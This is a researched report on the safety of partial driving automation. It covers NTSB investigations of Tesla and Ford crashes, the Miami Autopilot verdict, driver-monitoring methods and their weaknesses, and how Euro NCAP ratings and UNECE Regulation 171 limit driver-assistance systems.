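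In law, "deemed" means treated as true without proof. In the same introduction, UNECE concedes that driver monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind, and that no authority can guarantee that drivers have understood the instructions. Approval therefore depends on drivers' attention and understanding, which nobody can fully check.

### The case for accepting gaps

Incomplete help can still be useful. Ordinary cruise control detects nothing on the road, and drivers still find it useful. A car that holds its lane for two hours on a clear motorway spares the driver some work, even if it would hit a fallen ladder. UNECE counts greater comfort and a lower workload among the purposes of these systems. The reduction in workload may be smaller than it seems, since recent research that Mütze cites found no difference in workload between assisted and manual driving.

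Accepting gaps also makes the equipment cheaper. Rare situations are expensive to find and solve, and a system without a supervisor must keep driving for several seconds after one of its parts fails, which usually requires duplicates of some parts. If the driver covers all this, the maker can sell to many more people. Equipment that prevents 5% of crashes in the cars that have it, and is in half of all cars, prevents about 2.5% of all crashes, compared with about 1% for equipment that prevents half of crashes but is in only 2% of cars.

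The third advantage is that a supervised system can be released sooner. Suppose it would prevent a tenth of crashes now, and a system that needs no supervisor is ten years away. Waiting for the better system would mean accepting an extra year's worth of crashes over the decade. But this only holds if the supervised system prevents more crashes than it causes. The partial automation in older BMW and Nissan systems brought no measurable safety benefit, so drivers would have lost little more than some convenience by waiting. If Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving are even roughly right, more people would die if its release had to wait until it needed no supervisor.

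All these advantages depend on drivers covering the gaps. If they don't, selling a cheap system early and widely also puts many cars on the road with gaps that nobody is covering.

### Mountain View, 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious crashes in the United States and recommends changes but cannot require them. It investigated the crash of Walter Huang, who died on 23 March 2018 on a motorway he took to work several times a week. The lane markings had faded where a ramp branches off near Mountain View. Autopilot briefly lost track of the lane line and steered left into the gore, the triangle of road between the diverging lanes. The car accelerated from about 63 mph to nearly 71 mph and hit the crash cushion at the end of the barrier less than six seconds after it began steering left.

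Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking reacted, because their designers had built and tested them to recognise vehicles and the obstacle was a barrier. The emergency functions therefore had the same gap as the driver assistance, and only the driver could cover it.

Huang took no action, and a strategy game was active on his phone. In the previous 15 minutes, his hands had repeatedly left the wheel for more than ten seconds without the car giving a warning. The software then allowed up to three minutes without hands in such conditions. According to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, the NTSB unanimously attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to Huang's failure to respond. It also concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if someone had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had crushed 11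 days earlier.

Nation Thailand also reports that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot days before Huang's death, and that he had corrected it in time. He had told relatives that this had happened there more than once. So he knew exactly where this gap was and had covered it before. He would have learned nothing new about it from a clearer manual or a training course.

His earlier corrections show that drivers can compensate for a gap, but they have to do so nearly every time. Suppose a car steers towards a barrier on 20 of its owner's commutes every year. If she catches 98% of these errors, she will still hit the barrier after two and a half years on average.

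### Delray Beach, 2019, and Tesla's answer

Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a man was driving his Tesla Model 3 along US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. The road has a central median and a 55 mph limit, but 34 side roads and private driveways join it within five miles. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the driver set the cruise control to 69 mph 12.3 seconds before the crash and switched on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, 2.4 seconds later. About two seconds after that, the car stopped detecting his hands on the wheel. A lorry pulled out of a farm driveway without fully stopping at the stop sign and crossed in front of him at about 11 mph. Neither he nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and he died.

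Autopilot had been on for less than ten seconds, and at 69 mph the first hands-off warning would have come after about 25. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to act. Security video shows another car passing in front of the lorry about four seconds before the impact, and the lorry began to cross only after that. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 69 mph needs about 60 m to stop, so even an attentive driver would have had only roughly two seconds to start braking and still stop short of the trailer.

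According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for limited-access roads. US 441 is not one, but the software let him use it there. The NTSB had already investigated a similar death at Williston, Florida, in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot struck a lorry crossing its path. The board then recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to confine their systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied with the steps they were taking. Tesla sent no official reply, but during the Mountain View investigation it told the board that such limits do not apply at Level 2, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take control.

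Tesla's answer has some basis in SAE International's definitions, which leave it to the Level 2 driver to judge whether a road is suitable. But those definitions only describe the roles of the driver and the system, and they don't prevent a maker from enforcing the limits in its own manual. Autopilot already applied one rule based on the type of road. According to the NTSB, the 2018 software held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit on roads without a central divider and allowed up to 90 mph on roads with one. Tesla therefore let the type of road determine how fast Autopilot drove, but not whether it could be used. A check for a divider would not have been enough at Delray Beach, since US 441 has a median. The system would have needed data on the junctions, which a map could have provided.

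The NTSB concluded that by relying on drivers to always be attentive and to know where the system was suitable, Tesla had created "a system designed to fail". It also asked Tesla for any analysis of how drivers behave with Autopilot on. Tesla's lawyer replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits", and described the company's view as subjective and anecdotal. This lack of data is the weakest point in Tesla's position, because it matters little that Autopilot is safe with an attentive driver unless drivers are attentive. In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, who then chaired the board, wrote to Elon Musk and called on Tesla to act on the board's recommendations. The Star's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reports that she wanted the company to restrict where Autopilot works and ensure that drivers pay attention.

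The recommended safeguard would have kept Autopilot off at Delray Beach. The lorry would still have pulled out, but the driver would have been steering and probably looking ahead. The safeguard would have done less at Mountain View, which was the kind of divided motorway Tesla had designed Autopilot for. Only the worn lane markings made the road unsuitable, and a system that misreads them may not detect the error. Confining a system to suitable roads reduces its use elsewhere but does not fix its gaps on those roads.

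The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 and found that driver disengagement was critical in all of them. These cases are weak evidence of how often drivers fail, because investigators only see the failures. They do show that a driver who is responsible for covering a gap may not cover it, even if she knows about it. It is still reasonable to leave traffic lights to her, since she knows that every light is her job and can see it well ahead. But her supervision is a poor justification for a system that holds its lane for months and then steers out of it, because she has to notice something she has stopped expecting and correct it within seconds.

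### Who should answer for the gap?

Even if drivers covered the system's gaps well enough on average, relying on them to do so might be unfair to them. Mütze argues that the system does most of the work of controlling the car, while the driver gets an extra task that she hasn't been trained for and that people are known to do badly, and she is blamed when she fails at it. He thinks "supervisor" describes her better than "driver", and that each additional function the system takes over makes it harder to defend holding her responsible.

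George and colleagues cite research showing that people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, weakens as automation increases, and that people who don't feel they caused something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. A rule that holds the driver responsible may therefore do little to make her act as if she were responsible.

A driver chooses to switch the system on, enjoys the comfort and can switch it off. Those are fair reasons to blame someone who plays a phone game at 70 mph, which is wrong in any car, but weaker reasons to blame someone whose attention drifts. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* distinguishes intentional misuse from unintentional mind-wandering, and the Delray Beach driver's mind may have wandered. He was not texting or on a call, tests found no alcohol or common drugs, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used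 Autopilot. The driver's choice also doesn't justify the risk to people outside the car, who didn't choose the system and get none of the comfort.

Both the driver and the manufacturer can be responsible for a crash. After the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Tesla's design and NHTSA's lack of checks as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but a court can similarly divide fault among several parties.

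In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash caused by a distracted driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S with Autopilot engaged through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). He killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted and settled with the plaintiffs separately (Fortune, 2025). The jury still assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make McGee's inattention possible. They awarded Angulo $23.1 million and Benavides's estate $19.5 million in compensation, according to Autoblog's *Tesla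 Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The two sides disagree about the same question that divided Tesla and the NTSB. Tesla maintains that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported in November). The plaintiffs answer that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association objects that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

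The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. 凤凰网 reports that they want the appeal court to reverse the $243 million verdict against Tesla or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million if the court counts only what Tesla owes. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives makers a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

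If Tesla's $42.6 million in compensation is 33% of the total, the jury valued the harm at about $129 million. A maker that pays for only a third of the harm has a financial reason to add a safeguard only if it costs less than a third of the harm it prevents. With the punitive damages, Tesla would pay nearly twice the value of the harm. That may be too much for one crash, but many crashes never lead to a judgment, so a maker that paid only its share in the cases it lost would pay for much less than a third of the harm overall.

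The jury rejected the idea that a maker owes nothing because the driver was supposed to be watching, but one verdict under appeal doesn't settle how American courts will divide responsibility. Fortune notes that many similar cases were dismissed or settled before trial, and that Tesla turned down an offer to settle this one for $60 million. Legislators could also intervene. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

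### Taking the job away from the driver

If people supervise badly and the blame is hard to divide, a maker could stop asking them to supervise. Google did this early. Astro Teller, who ran its research division Google X, said in 2015 that people behind the wheel of earlier prototypes had quickly become complacent and were ill-prepared to take back control. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Vehicles* (2015) reports that Google therefore built its latest prototype without a steering wheel or pedals.

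Driverless Future's *Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot* (2013) argues that a driver cannot remember which situations a capable car can handle, and shouldn't have to, because a car full of sensors ought to detect its own limits and signal that it needs help. It also questions whether assistance can gradually grow into autonomy. A car that lets its driver look away must cope with a sudden cloudburst until she is ready to drive. If she needs ten seconds, the car travels 300 m at 108 km/h, and a car that can drive safely that far in heavy rain can probably drive much further.

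The last point has held up fairly well. Tesla's system now drives on most kinds of road and still needs a supervisor, so handling more situations has not by itself removed the need for one. The claim that a car should recognise its own limits is harder to accept. Rain is fairly easy to detect, but at Mountain View the car would have had to detect that it was misreading the road. It gave Huang no alert when it lost the lane line. A system without a supervisor has to solve this problem, which is a large part of why it takes longer and costs more to develop.

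Level 3 driving on motorways is a less drastic alternative. Mütze asks why regulators should extend supervised assistance at all when Level 3 lane keeping systems are already on sale. Mercedes was selling one, Drive Pilot, by 2024, and the rules allow such systems to drive at up to 130 km/h on motorways. Mütze points out that a Level 3 car that changes lanes by itself would offer any benefit that a supervised car doing so would, without the burden of supervision.

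That is persuasive for the roads and conditions where Level 3 works. Everywhere else, the choice is still between supervised assistance and none. Drive Pilot's sale proves that a maker can take on the responsibility, but not that most buyers would find the system useful often enough to pay for it. Makers also have a reason to hold back from offering Level 3. Robert Peterson, a liability expert at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that as drivers lose responsibility for what the car does, liability will move to the companies that make and sell it. A 2014 RAND report, which the magazine also cites, warned that this shift might slow the technology down. Calling a capable car Level 2 keeps more of the liability with its driver, unless juries decide otherwise.

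Level 3 doesn't entirely remove the problem of relying on a person. The driver must still take over on request, and can need many seconds to regain concentration. But she gets a clear request and some time to respond, and Huang had neither. Google's design avoids even this handover, but the car can go only where it can drive itself.

### Letting the machine back up the driver

A maker can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes, as automatic emergency braking already does. The rate of uncaught errors is then the driver's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the machine misses. A computer doesn't get bored or complacent, so that share won't rise just because the driver is careful.

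The earlier stop-sign example shows how much it can matter whether the driver or the car acts as the backup. The driver ran one sign in 10,000 unassisted, and the car ran about one in 1,100 under her supervision. If the same car only backs her up, it should miss few of her errors. Even if it missed half of them, because the signs she overlooks also tend to be the ones its cameras can't see, they would together run only one sign in 20,000.

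| Who drives | Who watches | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Nobody | 1 in 10,000 |
| Car | Person | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Person | Car | 1 in 20,000 |

The figures are invented, but the software and the person are the same in the last two rows. As long as she drives as carefully as before, a gap in a backup does no harm, because she is no worse off than she would be without the backup. Such a gap is therefore much easier to justify than one in a system that drives. The insurance data are consistent with this, since emergency braking reduced claims and partial automation did not reduce them further. Mütze opposes extending continuous assistance but does not object to emergency functions, and notes that the European Union has required emergency braking and emergency lane keeping on all new cars since July 2024.

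Like cruise control, a backup braking system must not keep braking for hazards that aren't there. Designers therefore let it act only when a crash is close, which limits what it can prevent. Today's backups also have large gaps at high speed. In 2020 the NTSB found that the emergency systems in the Tesla crashes were not designed to work consistently above 50 mph, and it recommended tests with barriers and crossing vehicles. Better perception would improve these systems without giving drivers less to do. But drivers might still follow more closely or glance at their phones more often if they trusted the system to brake in time.

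A gentler version has the machine steer continuously with the driver. In the simulator experiment by George and colleagues, people felt more in control when slight forces on the wheel matched what they meant to do. Shared steering keeps the driver's hands and attention on the steering, but it spares her less of the work. Emergency functions also spare her little, since they do nothing for her during two uneventful hours on the motorway. Many buyers want relief from those hours, so makers have a commercial reason to keep selling systems that drive while a person watches, even if it would be safer for the person to drive while the system watches.

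## Is it enough to monitor the driver, or must some functions be withheld?

As long as carmakers sell cars that drive while a person watches, they have two main remedies for over-reliance. The car can monitor the driver and warn her when her attention lapses, or the maker can withhold functions such as unprompted lane changes so that she still has to take part. Monitoring is easier to sell because the car keeps all its functions, but it works only if the sensors can detect inattention and the warnings restore her attention.

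### How a car checks on its driver

Most hands-on systems use the steering wheel to check for the driver's hands. As Carsten and colleagues explain, the software infers that a hand is there from its resistance when the steering motor turns the wheel. This takes time to measure, so the first warning typically comes 5 to 15 seconds after the driver lets go. In some Teslas and Hyundais sold in the United States, the delay has been as long as 70 seconds. Drivers can get round the sensor by nudging the wheel now and then, pressing a leg against it or fixing an object to it. The Tesla in the 2016 Williston crash had been on Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and its sensor had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

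Touch sensors in the steering wheel rim are quicker. One manufacturer claims its sensor responds within half a second and can distinguish a full grip from a fingertip touch. But a driver can hold the wheel properly while reading a message.

A camera addresses that problem more directly. It sits behind the wheel or near the windscreen and tracks the driver's eyes or, if it can't find them, estimates where she is looking from the position of her head. The software divides her surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the centre screen and the footwell, and times how long she looks at each. Bright sunlight, sunglasses or the steering wheel can stop the camera from working. Carsten and colleagues still consider eye tracking the most reliable method, which supports the industry's argument that cameras monitor drivers better than wheel sensors.

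When the software classes a driver as distracted, it starts a series of warnings. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on mapped motorways, did the following in its 2022 version:

1. After the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, the car displayed a message and sounded a chime. If she was looking at the instruments, it displayed only the message at first and added the chime three seconds later.
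2. If she still didn't look up, the car added a continuous sound and a warning she could feel.
3. If that failed too, the car braked to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it could not detect the lane lines.

The IIHS recommended a similar sequence in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020). Before stopping, the car would drop back from the vehicle ahead and pulse the brakes, which is hard to ignore. It would then switch on the hazard lights and slow gradually to a halt, preferably on the hard shoulder. Some systems at the time switched off when the driver ignored the warnings, which would have left nobody steering if the driver had fainted.

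The last step is a lock-out, which keeps the driver from using the assistance again on that trip. The IIHS wanted one after any such stop, or after a maximum number of reminders. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), the current test protocol of a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, offers bonus points for a lock-out after three distractions within half an hour. A warning interrupts one lapse, whereas the threat of losing the assistance gives the driver a reason to avoid the next one. The threat does not deter everyone, since some owners in the IIHS survey had been locked out.

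### Do warnings restore attention?

Experiments show that some warnings get a faster response than others. Carsten and colleagues report that a sound combined with a visual message works better than a visual message alone. In tests of collision warnings, tightening the seat belt appeared to work better than a vibrating seat, a sound or a message. But a driver who brakes promptly at a collision warning won't necessarily watch the road for the next half hour. Carsten and colleagues found no systematic comparison of warning strategies for supervising drivers.

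The warnings that people tolerate may be ones that work less well in the laboratory. A supplier of monitoring systems told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found a warning after two seconds of looking away annoying. A threshold of three seconds was therefore preferred, while carmakers have pushed for longer. An annoying warning can distract drivers, or lead them to disable the feature if the car allows that.

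In a test-track study by Yang and colleagues (2021), summarised by Carsten and colleagues, people used Tesla's Autopilot without holding the wheel, some while doing tasks such as choosing music. The car then signalled them to take over. Distraction lengthened the slow responses, measured at the 85th percentile, but not the average response time. Long glances away from the road also delayed responses, and on three occasions the driver did not respond at all. The slow responses matter more than the average because they are more likely to end in a crash.

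Even a prompt response doesn't prove that the driver is thinking about the road. The drivers who crashed in the Gothenburg experiment were looking at the object. When people are absorbed in a phone call or their mind wanders, their gaze tends to narrow towards the centre of the road and they check the edges less. Software that only measures time spent looking ahead will rate them as attentive. Carmakers told the European Commission that their monitoring technology could not detect this kind of inattention.

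Railways use a simpler check. British rules require a train driver to keep operating a pedal or another control, which shows that she is awake and able to respond. If she doesn't, an alarm sounds and then the train brakes. Carsten and colleagues doubt that such a check would work in a partially automated car, because frequent requests would annoy the driver and take her attention off the road.

### The BlueCruise crashes

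In early 2024, two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode were involved in separate fatal crashes on motorways at night. The Mach-E had better driver monitoring than the Teslas the NTSB had investigated before. Both cars drove into stationary vehicles without braking or swerving, moments after the car in front had swerved round the obstacle.

The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the centre screen three times, for four seconds in total, and each time looked back at the road for 0.4 seconds or less. The software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

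The software made this error because its five-second timer restarted whenever he looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. With such a timer, a driver can look away about 96% of the time and never receive a warning. Euro NCAP's stricter criteria, as NTSB describes them, call for a warning after three continuous seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and the driver has to look at the road for two seconds to restart the count. A driver who alternated between just under three seconds away and two seconds on the road could still look away almost 60% of the time, but would get more than a glimpse of the road with each look.

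This might not have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford had warned its driver twice, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. He was about 270 m from the Honda at the second warning. The recording shows that he glanced at the road at some point but went back to the screen. Stricter software might have warned him sooner or once more, but it could not have ensured that he kept watching the road afterwards.

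On 3 March in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made this worse. The monitoring software recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before impact. A picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably her phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

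NTSB investigators tested this explanation by placing another driver in the same position in a similar car. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways, the software consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera was mounted on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it could not detect anything between the wheel and the glass.

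Both crashes also involved a gap that Ford had chosen to leave. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, because Ford worried about false braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect systems of that generation to identify a stationary car confidently enough in such conditions. So above 65 mph at night, avoiding a stopped car was largely up to the driver, and the car's monitoring could not reliably detect whether she was watching for one.

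The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to over-reliance on the system. It listed the system's inability to detect the stationary Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to limit it as factors in Philadelphia. In March 2026 it asked Ford to make its monitoring count repeated short glances away from the road and detect when a driver is looking at a phone held in front of the road. Newsday reported that month that the Philadelphia driver was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence.

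The NTSB praised Ford for confining hands-free driving to suitable motorways and did not ask it to withdraw the feature, but it wanted limits on the system as well as monitoring of the driver. It criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits, for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was on, and for a speed-limit function that drivers could set to 20 mph above the limit. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would set maximum speeds for partial automation according to what the whole system can handle. Even when the driver's attention fails, such a limit would keep the car from travelling too fast for its sensors to deal with a stopped vehicle.

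### Does it matter whether the driver holds the wheel?

The BlueCruise crashes are weak evidence against hands-free driving in particular. The San Antonio driver could have used the navigation screen with one hand on the wheel. The Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on the wheel, which might have satisfied a sensor that measures resistance. Walter Huang's car required him to hold the wheel, and he still died in the Mountain View crash.

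Carsten and colleagues found little research that directly compares hands-on with hands-off use. They conclude that hands-off driving makes inattention worse, but that conclusion rests largely on the IIHS survey, in which the products and their users also differed in other ways. In later results that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one maker to 52% for another. In the Gothenburg experiment, where all the drivers had the same apparent automation, a hands-on rule made no difference to the crash rate.

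Drivers also don't always keep their hands on the wheel when a system requires it. According to the NTSB, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using one hands-on system in everyday driving received a warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average. Comparisons of hands-on and hands-off products therefore partly compare drivers who break the rule with drivers who are allowed to let go.

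The better argument for keeping hands on the wheel is that a steering fault can take a car to the lane line in under a second. A driver with her hands in her lap has to notice the movement and reach for the wheel before she can correct it. When a car is stopped 200 m ahead, how quickly she can grip the wheel matters much less than whether she is watching.

More capable steering seems to reduce attention even when the rule about hands stays the same. The NTSB cites Reagan and colleagues (2025), who compared generations of partial automation from the same maker. Drivers did considerably more things other than driving with the later generation, which steered for longer without interruption. Bainbridge would have predicted this result, but it doesn't show how many more of the system's errors the drivers missed.

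Designers can also use the steering to keep the driver involved. The IIHS complained in 2020 that Tesla's Autopilot cancelled lane centring when the driver made a small steering correction, and that several other systems resisted such corrections. Both designs discourage the driver from steering. The IIHS recommended steering that yields to the driver near the middle of the lane and becomes firmer as the car approaches the edge of the road or an occupied lane.

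Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose work the NTSB also cites, found that this kind of shared steering holds the car less precisely in its lane but keeps drivers more engaged. Drivers can feel that the lane keeping is imperfect, so they are less inclined to rely on it. This resembles making a system fail on purpose but avoids the objection to doing so, because a car that wanders slightly within its lane endangers nobody. Carsten and colleagues call the approach promising and want researchers to compare it with warnings. It works only if the driver is holding the wheel, so a maker that permits hands-off driving gives up this way of keeping the driver involved and has to depend more on the camera.

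### Should the driver confirm every lane change?

In 2020, the IIHS recommended that partially automated cars should not change lanes or overtake without input from the driver. Its researchers had reservations even about lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator, because a driver who only has to signal is more likely to lose track of the surrounding traffic and may signal without checking that the next lane is empty. The IIHS based its recommendations on dozens of academic studies, but these were mainly about how people supervise automation in general.

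The IIHS later turned its position into ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. To do well, a system must monitor the driver properly, escalate its reminders, have a suitable emergency procedure and involve the driver in every manoeuvre, so she has to start or confirm each lane change. The tests include holding a phone-shaped object and trying to fool the hands-on sensor with a weight on the wheel. According to Mütze, the IIHS rated none of the first 14 systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The magazine Consumer Reports also rates partial automation, and the NTSB notes that the two organisations have rated some of the same cars differently.

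These ratings measure how well a design follows the IIHS's recommendations, not how often the cars crash. The IIHS admits it lacks direct evidence on lane changes. It told Mütze's organisation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), that people still disagree about whether system-initiated manoeuvres cause crashes. Nobody knows which safeguards would keep the driver sufficiently involved, so the IIHS treats limiting the function as the safeguard.

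Mütze goes further and wants regulators to prohibit both hands-off driving and non-emergency system-initiated manoeuvres at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe, or at least that they do not make the roads more dangerous. He bases this on the precautionary principle, under which a policy that might harm the public should not go ahead without such agreement. He would put the burden of proof on the manufacturers.

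The industry argues that automatic lane changes reduce the driver's workload and errors, and that monitoring will warn anyone who mistakes assistance for full automation. The claim about errors is plausible because sensors can cover the blind spot continuously, whereas a driver may forget to check it. Mütze objects that the industry has offered no scientific evidence of a benefit compared with manual driving. Tesla's figures on lane-change collisions probably don't help, because its assisted and manual lane changes are unlikely to be comparable.

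Even if the industry is right about the sensors, that is no reason to remove confirmation, because the car can check the blind spot, choose the gap and steer in exactly the same way after the driver presses a button. Removing the button saves her a small effort but takes away a chance to catch a mistake. With confirmation, the car stays in its lane while she checks, whereas without it she has to notice what the car is doing and stop it before it reaches the next lane.

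Drivers may come to press the confirmation button without looking, in which case it protects nobody, and a car whose lane is ending may have to stop or hand over if the driver doesn't respond. These weaknesses make confirmation less useful but not harmful, as long as the car still does its own checks, so requiring it is a precaution with little downside while the evidence is missing. A ban on hands-off driving is harder to justify as a precaution because it removes more of the comfort people pay for, and the experiments do not clearly favour holding the wheel.

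### How Euro NCAP weighs assistance against engagement

Euro NCAP tries to combine the two remedies in a single grade. Its protocol, revised in July 2026, gives each car up to 100 points for vehicle assistance, which is how well the car controls its speed, follows traffic and steers. It gives up to 100 more for driver engagement, divided equally between four things: what the maker tells buyers, how clearly the car displays its status, how well it monitors the driver, and how it responds when she steers. The lower of these two scores becomes the car's "assistance competence". Euro NCAP then adds up to 100 points for safety backup, which covers emergency braking, blocked sensors and drivers who fall asleep or stop responding:

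total = the lower of vehicle assistance and driver engagement + safety backup

| Total out of 200 | Grade |
|---|---|
| 160 or more | Very good |
| 140 to 159 | Good |
| 120 to 139 | Moderate |
| 100 to 119 | Entry |

According to GB News' *The new rules aim to assess how vehicles deal with real-life scenarios*, the Porsche Macan scored 85% for assistance competence and 92% for safety backup. Its total of 177 points is well within the top grade. Competence is the lower of the assistance and engagement scores, so both were at least 85%. Euro NCAP tested the Macan before the 2026 protocol, so it might score differently now.

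Suppose a car scores 90 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 80 for safety backup. Under this rule, its total is 60 + 80 = 140, just enough for "good". Raising assistance from 90 to 100 would add nothing, but raising engagement from 60 to 80 would take the car to "very good". The maker therefore can't improve the car's grade with more capable assistance unless the car also does more to keep the driver involved.

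Parts of Euro NCAP's protocol reflect the arguments about monitoring and withholding. A wheel sensor that only measures resistance earns no points for detecting hands. In another test, a driver steers slightly to one side, as if to avoid a pothole. Euro NCAP gives most of the points for steering to cars whose lane centring stays on throughout this manoeuvre and resumes after the driver changes lane herself. It awards up to six points for assisted lane changes, which it defines as changes that the driver starts or confirms.

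In easy conditions, Euro NCAP lets carmakers delay the warning for a long look away from 3 seconds to 4.5 while the assistance is on. They must return to the 3-second manual-driving threshold in at least one type of situation where engagement is critical, such as complex traffic. The longer delay may make the warnings less annoying, but it gives drivers more time to look away in the quiet conditions where assistance makes them less attentive.

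A larger weakness is that the rule removes the reward for adding assistance without engagement but does not penalize it. The invented car would get the same 140 points if its assistance scored only 60, although drivers would probably supervise that version more closely. The four parts of the engagement score are also added together, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A car could score nothing for driver monitoring and still be graded "very good" if it got full marks for the other three parts, at least 75 points for assistance and 85 for safety backup.

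Euro NCAP partly closes this loophole through its better-known star rating. A car that offers assisted driving must earn at least half the points for driver monitoring, and at least half for its response to the driver's steering, before it can receive any driver-monitoring points towards its stars. A maker that neglects either one may keep a good grade for its assistance but risks a lower star rating for the whole car.

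## How do United Nations and European rules set the limits?

A poor Euro NCAP grade may reduce a car's sales, but a carmaker can't sell the car in Europe at all without type approval, which is a regulator's permission to sell a design. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation accept each other's approvals under it, so a carmaker needs approval from only one of them. Two of these regulations, No 79 on steering and the newer No 171, cover partial automation.

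### From a list of functions to a safety argument

Regulation 79, as amended before Regulation 171 appeared, lists separate requirements for each use of automatic steering. Authorities can check a car against this list fairly easily, but a maker can't get approval for a function that isn't on it, because there are no requirements for that function to meet. UNECE wrote Regulation 171 to fill this gap. It came into force on 22 September 2024 and lets authorities approve functions that go beyond the limits in Regulation 79. A steering function already approved under Regulation 79 doesn't need a second approval unless its maker declares it part of a driver control assistance system.

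Under Regulation 171, the maker describes how the system works, its boundaries and how a driver can cope when it fails. The authority audits this description and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The maker must also monitor the system after sale. UNECE combines these methods because nobody can test every situation a capable system will meet.

A drawback of this flexibility is that two authorities can disagree about whether a design keeps the driver sufficiently engaged, whereas a numerical limit is the same in every country. Since the other countries accept the approval, a maker also has a reason to apply to the authority it thinks is most likely to grant it.

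UNECE warns in the introduction that "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it. It requires makers to counter over-reliance, mainly by checking the driver's hands and eyes, rather than to make systems do less. It also sets conditions on when the car may start a manoeuvre and how fast it may go.

### How long may the driver look away?

The original text of Regulation 171 gives the longest delays a maker may allow at speeds above 10 km/h.

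| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | After 5 s, or 10 s if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road | After 5 s |
| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 10 s later | 3 s later |
| Instruction to take over steering | Not part of this sequence | Another 5 s later |
| Car begins to stop by itself | 10 s after the stronger request | 10 s after the stronger request |
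| Longest total | 25 to 30 s | 18 s |

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 m in the five seconds before the system must first ask the driver to look up, and 650 m in the 18 seconds before the car must begin to stop. Manufacturers can have the system warn the driver sooner or skip steps.

Like Ford's timer in the San Antonio crash, the regulation uses five seconds as the threshold for looking away and 0.2 seconds as the shortest look that can count as renewed attention. However, UNECE also requires the maker to deal with repeated short glances, for example by requiring a longer look before the timer restarts. A system that ignored such glances, as Ford's did, should therefore fail. The maker proposes how long the look must be and how many glances are too many, and the authority judges the proposal.

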